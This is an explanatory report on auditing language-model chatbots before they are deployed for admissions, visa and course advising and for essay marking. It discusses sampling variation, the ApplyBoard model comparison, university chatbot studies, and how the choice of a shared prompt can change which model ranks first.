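# Auditing language models before deployment in education and advising: reusable protocols and their limits

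## What a pre-deployment audit is and what decision it serves

A pre-deployment audit is a documented test of an AI system, done before students or staff rely on it, to inform a decision about its use. In education, the system is usually a chatbot that answers written questions about admissions, fees, courses or homework. A simple audit can consist of asking the chatbot a list of questions, recording its answers, and comparing them with the official rules or the answer key.

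Suppose a university is choosing among several suppliers' chatbots to answer questions about visas, fees and course requirements. Many of the users will live abroad, write in a second language and ask questions when the office is closed. If the chatbot leaves out a condition of the student visa, the applicant has no way of noticing, and the university may learn of the mistake only when a consulate refuses the visa.

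The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) describes how community college chatbots answered ordinary questions from journalists. The bots mostly handled general questions but did worse on specific ones. East Los Angeles College's bot gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. The Los Angeles district has approved about $3.8 million in chatbot contracts and amendments, running through 2029. At Fresno City College, a student got accurate information about free food on campus only after making a typing error in the question, and the journalists got the same result when they repeated it. One person testing the bot with fifty everyday questions for an afternoon before deployment could probably have found that problem before any student did.

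### The model and the product around it

A language model is trained on text and produces an answer to a written input. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in its *Glossary* that a model is not very good at answering questions after this stage alone. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human rankings of sample answers, until it works as an assistant. The training text may not include a given university's fee schedule, especially this year's.

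The university would buy a product that combines a model with instructions, documents, filters and an interface. Suppose an applicant writes that she has a three-year degree and asks whether she can apply for a one-year master's. The product searches the university's documents for passages that resemble her question and sends them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It also adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These might require the model to answer only from the retrieved pages and to send immigration cases to the international office. The model then writes an answer, which a filter may block if it contains abuse or private data. Otherwise, the interface displays the answer, with or without links to the sources.

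Any of these steps can make the answer wrong. Arizona State University's platform for building chatbots lets staff choose whether a chatbot retrieves only the closest-matching passage, that passage and its neighbours, or the whole document. If the rule on three-year degrees is in one passage and the exception is in the next, that setting may decide whether the applicant learns of the exception, and a better model would not help. Officials at the California colleges also blame configuration and source material for their chatbots' faults. They have an interest in defending their contracts, but they are probably right about some of it. The Los Angeles chatbot relies on a library of stored questions that staff may review only once or twice a year, and such a library becomes outdated whatever software uses it.

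*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit: a governance audit examines the company that develops a model, a model audit examines the model before its release, and an application audit examines an application built on it. A university is unlikely to be able to audit the developer. It can test a model on its own, and often should when choosing one to build on, but its applicants will use the finished application. *TAMUSA-Chat* (2026), an account of a university chatbot project, warns that "dropping in" an off-the-shelf chatbot on a university website "invites misinformation and liability".

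### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes in tokens, fragments of text that for Claude average about 3.5 English characters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one, drawing it at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

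Suppose a student asks how many hours a week a visa holder may work, and the model gives "20" a probability of 0.8 and "24" a probability of 0.2. A temperature of 1 doesn't change those probabilities, so about one student in five gets the answer "24". The chance of "24" falls to about 6% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to a third at a temperature of 2.

Answers are not fully repeatable even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which varies with load, affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. A tiny difference can swap the two most probable tokens, and because each token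 becomes part of the input for the next, the two answers can then become very different.

A buyer often cannot reduce the variation anyway. According to Anthropic's change log, *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets any temperature other than the default. GPT-5 does not offer the setting either, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran it three times on the same job, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. An applicant who asks about her visa gets one answer, not the average, so an auditor has to ask each question several times.

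### How an audit differs from other tests

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an entity's actions or properties, followed by a report to the people concerned. Several other kinds of test also produce evidence about chatbots, and suppliers' brochures tend not to distinguish between them.

A public benchmark is a published set of questions with a fixed scoring method that anyone can use to test a model. Benchmark scores are easy to look up, but they are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular setting. The clearest figures come from *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026), which covers six models in Nigerian financial technology. Mistral Small had a harmful output rate of 99.4% before remediation, and GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 81.8% of legitimate bank messages.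 Two familiar safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and HarmBench, contain no Nigerian bank messages, so a buyer who relied on them would not have learned of either failure. Student advising depends at least as much on local details, such as fee deadlines and visa conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a method for organisations to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

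The Nigerian test cost under $2.50 in model usage fees. That figure excludes the main expense, which is paying people to write the questions and check the answers.

An audit measures a product's answers, while a classroom trial or a pilot in an advising office measures what happens to the students who use it, such as whether they learn more or apply on time more often than students without it. A pilot can mislead if it only asks students whether they are happy. *TAMUSA-Chat* recounts a study at University of London Worldwide in which 85% of students had positive attitudes to an AI study companion, but their written comments criticised its inadequate responses. A pilot on visa advice also exposes real applicants to the product's errors, which is a good reason to audit first.

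In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the product misbehave. They try to get it to ignore its instructions, reveal private records or give abusive replies. An audit mostly tests the product with questions that ordinary applicants ask, in the words they would use.

Monitoring starts after launch and catches errors caused by later changes. The East Los Angeles bot identified the college's president as a man who had left the post the year before. That answer may well have been correct when the college installed the bot, in which case no test before launch could have caught the error.

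In Arizona State's pre-release guide, the required combination of these methods depends on who will use the chatbot. An internal staff assistant needs only automated testing. A student-facing chatbot also needs manual testing, such as red teaming, and a public-facing one needs a pilot as well. Teams should allow at least four weeks for the automated tests, one or two weeks for red teaming and two months for the pilot. The visa chatbot is public-facing because applicants are not yet students, so it would need all three. Running them in sequence would take more than three months. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 within four months in 2026, so by the time a university finishes testing a model, its supplier may want to install a different one.

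### The core design, and what counts as an error

A common design for comparing candidates changes only the model. The auditor writes one system prompt, gives it to every model with the same questions, and scores all the answers with the same measures against the same references, meaning the answer key or dated source documents. This makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models rather than the test. Daitx and Amar (2025), in *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, offer this design as a reusable protocol for education and advising. It suits bare models better than finished products, which usually come with a supplier's own system prompt. For those products, the university can keep only the questions and measures fixed.

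The errors an audit should catch depend on the model's job. In advising, an error is a false statement or an omission that changes what the student ought to do. A chatbot makes an error of omission if it correctly lists the passport, the letter of acceptance and the application form but leaves out proof of funds. An auditor can catch this by checking the answer against the government's page as it stood on a given date. The student usually cannot catch it, and later loses money or misses an enrolment window. Bryan Hartanto, an Indonesian engineering student at Santa Monica College, told The Markup that he found his college's newer chatbot a useful starting point but would still take visa questions to a human, because a wrong answer could endanger his status.

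A chatbot can give a correct answer and still fail as a tutor. For example, a student stuck on an equation asks for help, the chatbot prints the full solution, and the student copies it. The answer would get full marks for accuracy, but it is an example of answer leakage, in which a tutor gives away the solution it was meant to help the student find. If the university later wants to offer its visa chatbot as a homework helper, the advising audit will be of almost no use.

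### Three decisions

The university can use an audit to reject a product, to choose among several, or to permit one for a limited use. Each decision needs different evidence, and treating evidence for one as evidence for another causes a lot of confusion.

Rejecting a product requires the least evidence. If a chatbot wrongly tells applicants from some country that they don't need a visa, and repeats the mistake when the auditor asks again, the university can reject it without testing a representative sample or comparing it with rivals. The university must first rule out a fault in the test, such as an outdated reference or a setting that the supplier could correct in a day. It should also write down before the audit which errors disqualify a product, because every chatbot will get something wrong, and people who have already seen the results can usually find a reason to excuse their favourite.

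The shared design is most useful for choosing between products, since that requires comparing them. Arizona State University has run its automated test on suppliers' products, and its lead data scientist, Wenxing Liu, says in the university's article *Evaluation framework sets a new benchmark for ethical AI* that it is "very straightforward" to tell which is significantly better. But the best candidate may still be bad. The same article reports that all 20 models on the university's chatbot-building platform scored up to standard, after a comparison with ordinary base GPT models. Because all 20 passed, the result doesn't help anyone choose among them, and matching a base model is no evidence that any of them can handle visa rules.

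Permission is the hardest decision because it depends on the finished product's absolute error rate on the questions students will really ask. Small tests are weak evidence of this rate. A product that errs on 3 visa questions in every 100 has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing a 100-question test without a mistake. The Los Angeles colleges average 5,000 to 7,000 chatbot interactions a month. If one in a hundred contained a serious error, 50 to 70 people would be misinformed every month, and the university would have to know whether the answers link to the official page and whether those people can easily reach a member of staff. Liu calls Arizona State's automated test a "preliminary screening", and the university requires a human evaluation before it adopts a chatbot.

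Auditors also need to test the limits on a permitted use. If the university allows the chatbot to answer questions about fees and courses but wants staff to handle visa questions, the auditor has to ask visa questions and check whether the chatbot refers them to staff. Approving each function separately also suits the products on the market. In *What's Out There?*, an American Institutes for Research scan of AI tools for schoolteachers, Circi, Abeysinghe and colleagues found that most tools bundle several functions and warned that a tool may do one well and another poorly.

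### Who runs the audit

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the product. In a first-party audit, a company tests its own product. In a second-party audit, the other party to the contract tests it or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body tests it, typically against standards fixed in advance. A university testing a supplier's chatbot is in effect a second party. If it builds the chatbot itself, it becomes a first party and may be tempted to judge its own product leniently.

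Suppliers know their products best and have the most to gain from a good result. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the fact sheets that AI suppliers filled in for public-sector buyers, which include questions about how they measure performance and how well the product currently performs. The suppliers often gave meaningful information about intended use but little about evaluation. None of the evaluations they reported used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not rerun the tests or compare suppliers' figures. The evidence in schools looks no better. Circi and colleagues found no independent evidence of efficacy for most of the teachers' tools in their scan, and the marketing relied on anecdotes and testimonials.

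Independence also depends on who pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* points out that a consultant hired by the supplier may be called a "third party" and still not count as external oversight. Journalists and academics have no such tie and have exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, though their work isn't conventionally called auditing. In California, reporters published the chatbots' wrong answers when the contracts were already in force.

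## A complete example: fourteen model configurations tested on study-abroad advice

ApplyBoard is a Canadian company that helps students apply to universities abroad, often through recruitment agents. In November 2025 two of its staff, Daitx and Amar, published a comparison of nine language models on questions that such students ask. They ran five of the models both with and without "thinking" (working through intermediate steps before answering), for a total of fourteen configurations. All nine models date from 2025 and have newer successors, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still worth following step by step.

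### The questions and the marks

The questions came from ApplyBoard's advising work. Many of them cross several subjects, which the paper calls domains. A student who asks whether she can study in a given country needs to know about immigration, money, admissions and deadlines. For each question, the authors specified the domains that a good answer should cover. They then gave every model the same system prompt and questions.

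A judge marked each answer correct, partial or wrong. In the paper's main example, a student asks which documents she needs to start a study permit application. A correct answer lists the passport, the letter of acceptance, proof of funds, the application form and, where they apply, photos or biometrics. An answer is partial if it leaves out proof of funds or adds an unneeded passage about housing, and wrong if it leaves out the passport.

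A middle mark is a good idea, since right-or-wrong marking would put a nearly complete answer in the same class as one on an unrelated subject. But this one is too broad, because it covers both needless additions and serious omissions. A needless paragraph about housing takes a minute to read, whereas leaving out proof of funds may well get a student's application refused. The paper's introduction gives a visa's financial threshold as an example of a "crucial condition". An organisation that borrows the scale should decide for each question, before testing, which omissions make an answer wrong.

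### With and without reference documents

The study measured accuracy in two settings. In the first, the model answers from memory, with no documents. This setting suits questions whose answers rarely change, such as what to include in a general checklist for studying abroad. It also tests whether the model recognises which domains a question belongs to.

The second setting is for rules that change or differ between countries. The authors attached recent government pages, university requirements and articles from ApplyBoard's knowledge base to the prompt as references. A language model acting as judge compared the answer with those references, wrote a short rationale and chose a mark. If a student asks whether her passport lets her enter two countries without a visa, an answer that is right about one country and vague about the other is partial, while one that promises visa-free entry where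 the government page requires a visa is wrong.

The authors used the same dated snapshot of the references for all the models. Otherwise, if a government changed a rule during testing, the models tested later would be graded against a different answer key. Freezing the references takes little effort, and every audit of this kind should do it.

An auditor who wants to know how much the documents help should ask the same questions in both settings. The paper suggests that the two settings suit different kinds of question. If so, the difference between a model's scores in the two settings would reflect how hard the questions were as well as how much the documents helped. The second setting is also easier than real use, because people chose the references, while a finished product has to find the right page by itself and sometimes fails.

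The paper gives the accuracy results only as a chart and a description. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o4-mini were both in the top group. Without references, thinking tended to broaden the answers, which helped on questions that spanned several domains but lowered scores on simple ones. With references, thinking helped some models organise the rules but led others, mostly the smaller ones, to add conditions that were not in the documents.

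Daitx and Amar attribute GPT-5's success to compact answers and o4-mini's to breadth. Their results table makes this doubtful, since GPT-5 averaged 793 tokens per answer and o4-mini 496. The explanation could still hold if GPT-5 wrote much shorter answers in the accuracy test, or if the token counts include reasoning that a student would not see. Daitx and Amar also promised figures on whether the first domain a model chose was an expected one, but reported none.

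### Support and relevance

The rest of the study uses three automated measures to test whether the answers stay within the references. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the references support, and answer relevancy is how directly the answer addresses the question. The third measure, ANAH v2, breaks an answer into small units and scores how many of them the references contradict or fail to support, so a lower score is better. The study also tried a fourth tool, HHEM-2.1, but the main results exclude it because it could process only 512 tokens at a time, and the average answer was longer than that in eight of the fourteen configurations.

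These are six of the fourteen rows that Daitx and Amar report. The composite column is their own index of the three measures, and lower is also better for it.

| Configuration | Faithfulness | Relevancy | Unsupported claims (ANAH v2) | Composite | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 558 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 793 |
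| GPT-5 thinking | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 883 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 492 |
| GPT-OSS 20b | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 622 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest faithfulness of the fourteen configurations, at 0.84, which means that the references did not support about one in six of its claims. Some of those claims may still have been true. GPT-OSS 20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, tied with Claude Sonnet 4 for the highest relevancy but had the lowest faithfulness. Its answers were on topic and would probably have impressed readers who did not check them, but the references did not support about half of its claims.

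The same thing happened in a test of an admissions chatbot at Marburg University in Germany. *Marcel* (Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on questions that the university's documents could answer. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.33 on faithfulness and 0.73 on relevance, while the 27B version scored 0.71 and 0.70. Buyers should never choose a model on relevance alone, since here that would have meant picking the much less faithful one.

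More worryingly, the two measures of support in the ApplyBoard study also disagree with each other. Thinking lowered faithfulness in four of the five models tested with and without it, and left it unchanged in the fifth. By ANAH v2, thinking reduced unsupported claims in four of the five and made no difference in the other. GPT-5 with thinking has one of the worst faithfulness scores in the study but ties for the best ANAH v2 score. The authors attribute the disagreement to faithfulness scoring the answer as a whole and ANAH v2 scoring it piece by piece. But faithfulness is itself the share of claims that are supported, so this doesn't explain much. The two tools may differ in what they count as a claim, or in how closely a reference must match it. Someone who ran only one of them could be confident but wrong about whether to switch thinking on.

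### Matching the model to the task

Daitx and Amar conclude that the models performed about equally well overall but had different strengths. They advise using models that stay close to the references for eligibility and compliance questions, and models with high relevancy for students who are still exploring their options. The models used for exploration should have safeguards, such as an instruction to answer only from the supplied sources, a requirement to cite them, and permission to decline when the evidence is insufficient.

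The principle is sensible, because a student wondering which countries teach marine biology can tolerate a loose answer better than a student asking about a visa condition. The evidence for applying it to these models is weaker. The paper describes strengths by brand, crediting Gemini with faithfulness and Claude with relevancy. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher on faithfulness than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking had the lowest relevancy of all fourteen configurations, so a buyer should choose by configuration rather than by model family.

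High faithfulness is also not enough for eligibility questions, because an answer can omit a requirement. If a visa requires five documents and an answer lists only three of them, every claim in the answer is supported, but an applicant who relies on it is still refused. The accuracy marks should catch such omissions, but the results table leaves them out, so it doesn't show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a complete answer. The authors set out to learn what share of the errors came from incompleteness and what share from unsupported claims, but their conclusion doesn't report either figure.

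The study starts from the premise that students' questions mix several domains, and a student may move from exploring options to asking about eligibility within one sentence. A product that uses a different model for each kind of question therefore also needs a way to sort them, which the auditor has to test too.

### What another organisation can copy, and what it cannot check

A university could copy most of the design in a few weeks: drawing questions from real advising work, listing the domains each answer should cover, using the three marks, freezing the references, and measuring support and relevance separately. The scoring tools are public. The university would still have to write its own questions, because its applicants and rules differ from ApplyBoard's.

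Readers cannot check the results because the paper does not report the number of questions, the text of the system prompt, the identity of the judge, how often the judge agreed with human graders, or confidence intervals, which would show how much of a difference could be due to chance. It also omits the formula for the composite index, although the published values are close to a plain average of the three measures. The missing prompt may matter most, because it might have told the models to answer only from the references, and that instruction could change a faithfulness score by more than the choice of model does.

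The questions are internal, and ApplyBoard works in the sector it tests. It sells an AI adviser called Abbie, built on OpenAI's GPT models, and its launch announcement quotes Amar praising the product. The results do not seem to promote Abbie, since two Gemini models share the best composite score. The firm also has reasons to want an honest comparison. In *ApplyBoard launches new AI feature for student applications* (2025), a trade news report reposted by BUILA, an ApplyBoard director says the firm compared the latest models before updating its technology.

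The references are a more likely source of bias. ApplyBoard's *The Fastest and Easiest Way to Navigate the Student Journey* lists the firm's knowledge base among Abbie's sources, and that knowledge base also supplied some of the study's references. A model that accurately repeats an ApplyBoard article scores well even if the article is out of date or omits an option the firm doesn't offer. A university using its own web pages as references would have the same problem, so someone in its international office should first check those pages against the government's.

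Most outsiders can no longer rerun the original comparison. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company stopped serving Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own platforms in February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 in June, which removes four of the fourteen configurations. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which account for four more, on 11 December 2026. Google still serves the Gemini 2.5 models, but since September it has offered them only to customers who had used them before. Anyone can still download and run GPT-OSS 20b, which came last in the comparison.

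### Three university chatbots

Old Dominion University in Virginia has built an assistant that plans a student's remaining semesters. In *A Large Language Model-Based Academic Advising Assistant for Engineering Technology Students* (2026), Kuzlu, Jovanovic and Smith describe and demonstrate the system and state that it can "significantly improve the student experience", but they report no evaluation. GPT-4o mini does nearly all of the scheduling. The team plans a separate rule engine to reject schedules that break prerequisites or credit limits, but has not built it. For now the software makes only minimal checks on the model's reply, such as whether it is valid JSON, a data format. A plan that puts an advanced course before its prerequisite could pass. The university's registration system would block the student from enrolling in that course, but perhaps not until several semesters later,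 when the mistake has already delayed graduation. Testing these plans would be easier than testing visa advice, because a short program can compare each plan with the published prerequisites and needs no judge.

The Marburg study is small, but its methods are clear. Trienes and colleagues collected 95 questions from six months of emails to the university's support offices and wrote a reference answer to each. They generated three answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the scores. They print their prompts and name the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. That model was also one of those tested, which is a weakness, but readers who know this can allow for it.

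They also tested whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the evidence, a behavior that Daitx and Amar recommend but do not measure. The university's documents lacked the answers to 19 of the 95 questions, including one from an applicant who wanted to defer admission if the visa arrived late. Gemma 3 27B correctly declined about 68% of the time. When the researchers replaced the chatbot's search step with a perfect one, the figure rose to 93%, so irrelevant search results probably led to many of the unwarranted answers. Nineteen questions are too few for a precise rate, but any advising audit can include some such questions with little extra work.

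At Korea University, the main problem was that the right answer depended on the student, because graduation rules vary by department, year of admission and type of degree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *hoBIT*, built a test of 1,800 items by combining 60 invented student profiles, 10 advising topics and 3 ways of phrasing the question. A conventional chatbot scored 0.29 on their main measure without the student's profile and 0.62 with it. Their own system, which asks the student for missing details before it answers, scored 0.63 without having the profile in advance. Answers to visa questions also depend on the student's nationality, so an auditor should either include it in the question or check that the product asks for it.

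Kim and colleagues print the formula for their main measure, so readers can judge whether it is too harsh on badly sourced answers. It is the square root of the product of two scores, one for the answer's correctness and one for citing the right source. An answer with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for its source gets 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5. The researchers also showed 48 students pairs of answers without revealing which system wrote them. The students preferred the new system 354 times and the conventional one 61 times, with 55 ties. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the students rated the same ten questions whatever their department, so many were judging rules that did not apply to them.

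The main test is also flawed because GPT-4o mini helped write the questions, wrote the answers, and served as one of the two judges. But the team has released its questions and prompts, so another university could replace that judge and see whether the result holds. Anyone who wants to repeat the original run first has until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o mini.

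## The fixed shared prompt

In a comparison like ApplyBoard's, the auditor gives every model the same system prompt, called the shared prompt, and never changes it. For an advising chatbot, this prompt might instruct the model to answer questions from international applicants, rely only on the attached documents, say when they don't contain the answer, and stay under 200 words.

### What else has to stay fixed

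A model's answer depends on more than the prompt. If only one of two models can search the web, their scores on questions about this year's visa fees will mostly reflect the search tool. The auditor therefore has to give every model the same tools, the same documents in the same order, and the same limit on answer length. The tests should also all run within a few days of each other, since suppliers update their models.

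NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), testing guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, adds that auditors should record the temperature, how much reasoning the model does before it answers, whether its safeguards are on, and which company hosts it. The host matters most for open models, because many companies offer them and the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

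Identical settings can put some models at a disadvantage. Two suppliers' "medium" reasoning settings may produce very different amounts of reasoning. A cap of 500 tokens may be ample for a model that answers at once, but a model whose reasoning counts towards the cap may run out before it writes anything for the student to read. An auditor can try a handful of questions first and, if any answers stop mid-sentence, raise the cap for every model. The best reasoning level to use is probably the one the university would pay for.

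### The argument for one prompt

The case for a shared prompt is an argument about causes:

1. Every model received the same prompt, questions, documents and settings, and the same grader marked all the answers.
2. If everything except the model is the same, the model must be the cause of any difference in scores.
3. So the difference in scores is due to the models.
4. So the university should choose the model with the higher score.

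Leaving chance aside, the argument is sound as far as step 3. Step 4 needs another premise, which is that the prompt suits every model equally well. In this invented example, it doesn't:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 72 |
| Model Y | 74 | 81 |

An auditor who uses prompt 1 will report that X wins by 6 points, and an auditor who uses prompt 2 will report that Y wins by 9. Both kept everything else equal, and both are right that the models caused the difference, but each measured it for only one prompt. Switching from prompt 1 to prompt 2 lowers X's score by 8 points and raises Y's by 7. Because the gap between the models depends on the prompt, which statisticians call an interaction, no single number describes it.

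Auditors also don't pick prompts at random, because they usually try a prompt on some model, probably the one the office already uses, and reword it until the answers look right. If that model is X, they will tend to end up with something like prompt 1, and Y will rank lower even though no one intended it.

*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the best prompt templates did not transfer from one model to another, even within the same model family. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that a search can find the passages closest to a question. Choosing among about 40 prompts per task could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompt.

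### Marking essays at three universities

The most thorough evidence from education concerns marking rather than advising. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments that university staff had already marked (133 from Cambridge, 456 from Manchester Metropolitan and 172 from Nottingham). The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, as they stood in March 2026, all at temperature zero.

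The researchers built 27 prompts by combining three choices with three options each (3 × 3 × 3 = 27):

- **Criteria:** the prompt contained no marking criteria, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the university's full criteria.
- **Past grades:** it gave no information about them, the share of earlier work in each grade, or those shares plus a warning that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle.
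- **Method:** it asked for a mark directly, for a judgement on each criterion before the mark, or for a degree class before the exact mark.

The researchers set aside 153 assignments for choosing prompts and kept the other 608 for the final test. Each model marked the 153 under all 27 prompts. For each model, they then selected the prompt with the smallest root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's mark and the human's, so large misses count heavily.

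| Model | Its best prompt | Error with best prompt | Error with worst prompt | Error on the 608 test assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Grade summary; past grades and warning; criterion by criterion | 8.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No criteria; past grades; criterion by criterion | 8.6 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No criteria; past grades; degree class first | 10.5 | 11.7 | 9.6 |

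Each model had a different best prompt. Gemini's error varied by 3.3 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT's varied by only 0.7. Including the full criteria raised Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks and made practically no difference to the other two models. A careful auditor would probably have included the full criteria in a shared prompt, since human markers use them, and this would have put only Gemini at a disadvantage.

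The full grid of results resembles the X and Y example. GPT had the smallest error under 23 of the 27 prompts and Gemini under the other four, so an auditor who picked one shared prompt would very likely have declared GPT the winner. But when each model used its own best prompt, Gemini had the smallest error. On the 608 test assignments, the three models were almost level and Claude's deficit of nearly two marks had disappeared, so neither verdict would have been reliable. Results on the assignments used to choose the prompts would not have shown this.

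### Agreement at each university

Corsi and colleagues measure agreement mainly with quadratic weighted kappa. To calculate it, put the marks that occur in order and count how many steps separate the machine's mark from the human's on each assignment. Square these numbers and take their average. Then do the same for random pairs, matching machine marks with human marks regardless of which assignment they belong to. Kappa is one minus the ratio of the two averages:

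kappa = 1 − (average squared gap for real pairs ÷ average squared gap for random pairs)

If the average squared gap is 4 for the real pairs and 10 for the random ones, kappa is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a mark four steps off counts sixteen times as much as a mark one step off.

The best kappa was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three figures come from averaging the three models' marks, but the best single model did nearly as well at each university. GPT was the best single model at Cambridge, with 0.609. Claude was the best at Nottingham (0.409) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.334), where GPT had the lowest kappa of the three. If either of those universities had chosen a model based on Cambridge's result, it would have picked the one that agreed least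 with its own staff.

The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and the universities' different mixes of grades explain only about 0.4 of that. The human marks could account for part of the unexplained gap, because each assignment had only one agreed mark, so the researchers could not tell a model's mistake from an unusual decision by the marker. In earlier studies of university marking, correlations between human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. GPT's rank correlation with the staff at Cambridge, 0.67, is within that range, but Claude's at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.43, is just below it.

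All three models squeezed their marks towards the middle, and no prompt or combination of models fixed this fault, which was the most serious. Two assignments that human markers placed 10 marks apart were typically only 2.5 to 3 marks apart in the models' marking. On average, the models' combined mark was nearly 12 marks too high for work below 50 and nearly 12 too low for first-class work. The warning about bunching did not improve any model's accuracy. Averaging the models' marks helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

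Corsi and colleagues also state that no prompt was best at every university, but the evidence for this is limited. Only 27 complete assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham were available for choosing among 27 prompts, so chance could easily determine which prompt came first. The researchers acknowledge this, and for that reason chose each model's prompt using the pooled assignments. The differences between models are better supported because they are based on pooled data from all three universities.

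### Wording and content

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from crude scoring. Many tests use a rigid rule, such as looking for an exact phrase. If a reworded prompt leads a model to express the right answer differently, the rule marks it wrong. They gave seven models 12 rewordings of the prompts for six benchmarks. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on a science test, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two prompts put the models in the same order.

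This is good news for advising audits, which usually grade by meaning. But the improvement was smaller on harder questions. On a graduate-level science test, the rank correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50. And when people checked a sample of answers by hand, at least one of the 12 prompts changed the verdict on 27% of the questions.

Hua and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts and the format of the answers, while Corsi and colleagues changed what the prompts asked for and what information they contained. Rigid matching can't explain the marking results, because a mark is a number. Advising prompts differ in content too. One might say "answer only from the attached documents" and another "be as helpful as you can", and there is no reason to expect every model to respond to that change in the same way. An auditor probably doesn't need to worry about synonyms but should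 still worry about changes in what the prompt requires.

The auditor also has to keep the judge's prompt fixed. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts on a reading test, but in none on a dialogue test.

### Three designs and their costs

According to NAAIMES, evaluators should always score every model the same way, but whether to give every model the same prompts depends on what they want to learn. Suppose a university has four candidate models and 200 questions, and asks each question three times. It could use one shared prompt, a panel of five prompts, or a prompt tuned for each model. Suppose it tunes the prompts by trying ten candidates per model, running each candidate once on 50 of the questions, and keeps the other 150 questions for comparing the models.

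| Design | Question it answers | Answers to collect and grade | Winner in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | Which model does best with this prompt? | 2,400 | X with prompt 1, Y with prompt 2 |
| Panel of prompts | Which model does well across reasonable prompts? | 12,000 | Y, by 77.5 to 76 on average |
| Tuned prompt for each model | Which model does best once someone has adapted the prompt to it? | 3,800 | Y, by 81 to 80 |

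One shared prompt is the right design when the university has already settled on its prompt, perhaps because its lawyers have approved the text, and will use it with whichever model it chooses. It then doesn't matter that Y could have done better with other instructions, because the university won't use them.

A panel of prompts suits a university that expects its own prompt to keep changing, as most do once staff start adding rules. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with ten ordinary system prompts, which gave instructions such as being concise, checking the answer carefully, or replying only with the letter of the chosen option. It reports each model's mean score on three multiple-choice benchmarks and its standard deviation across the ten prompts. The standard deviations ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points and are converted into grades modelled on credit ratings,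 with AAA for the steadiest quarter of models and BBB for the least steady.

Reporting the spread of scores across prompts is useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored between 71 and 77 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark under eight of the prompts, but 51 and 45 under the other two. An auditor who used only one of those eight would have missed the drop. The drop may be partly a scoring problem of the kind that Hua and colleagues describe, because a fixed rule extracted the chosen option from the model's text, but it is worth knowing about before launch either way.

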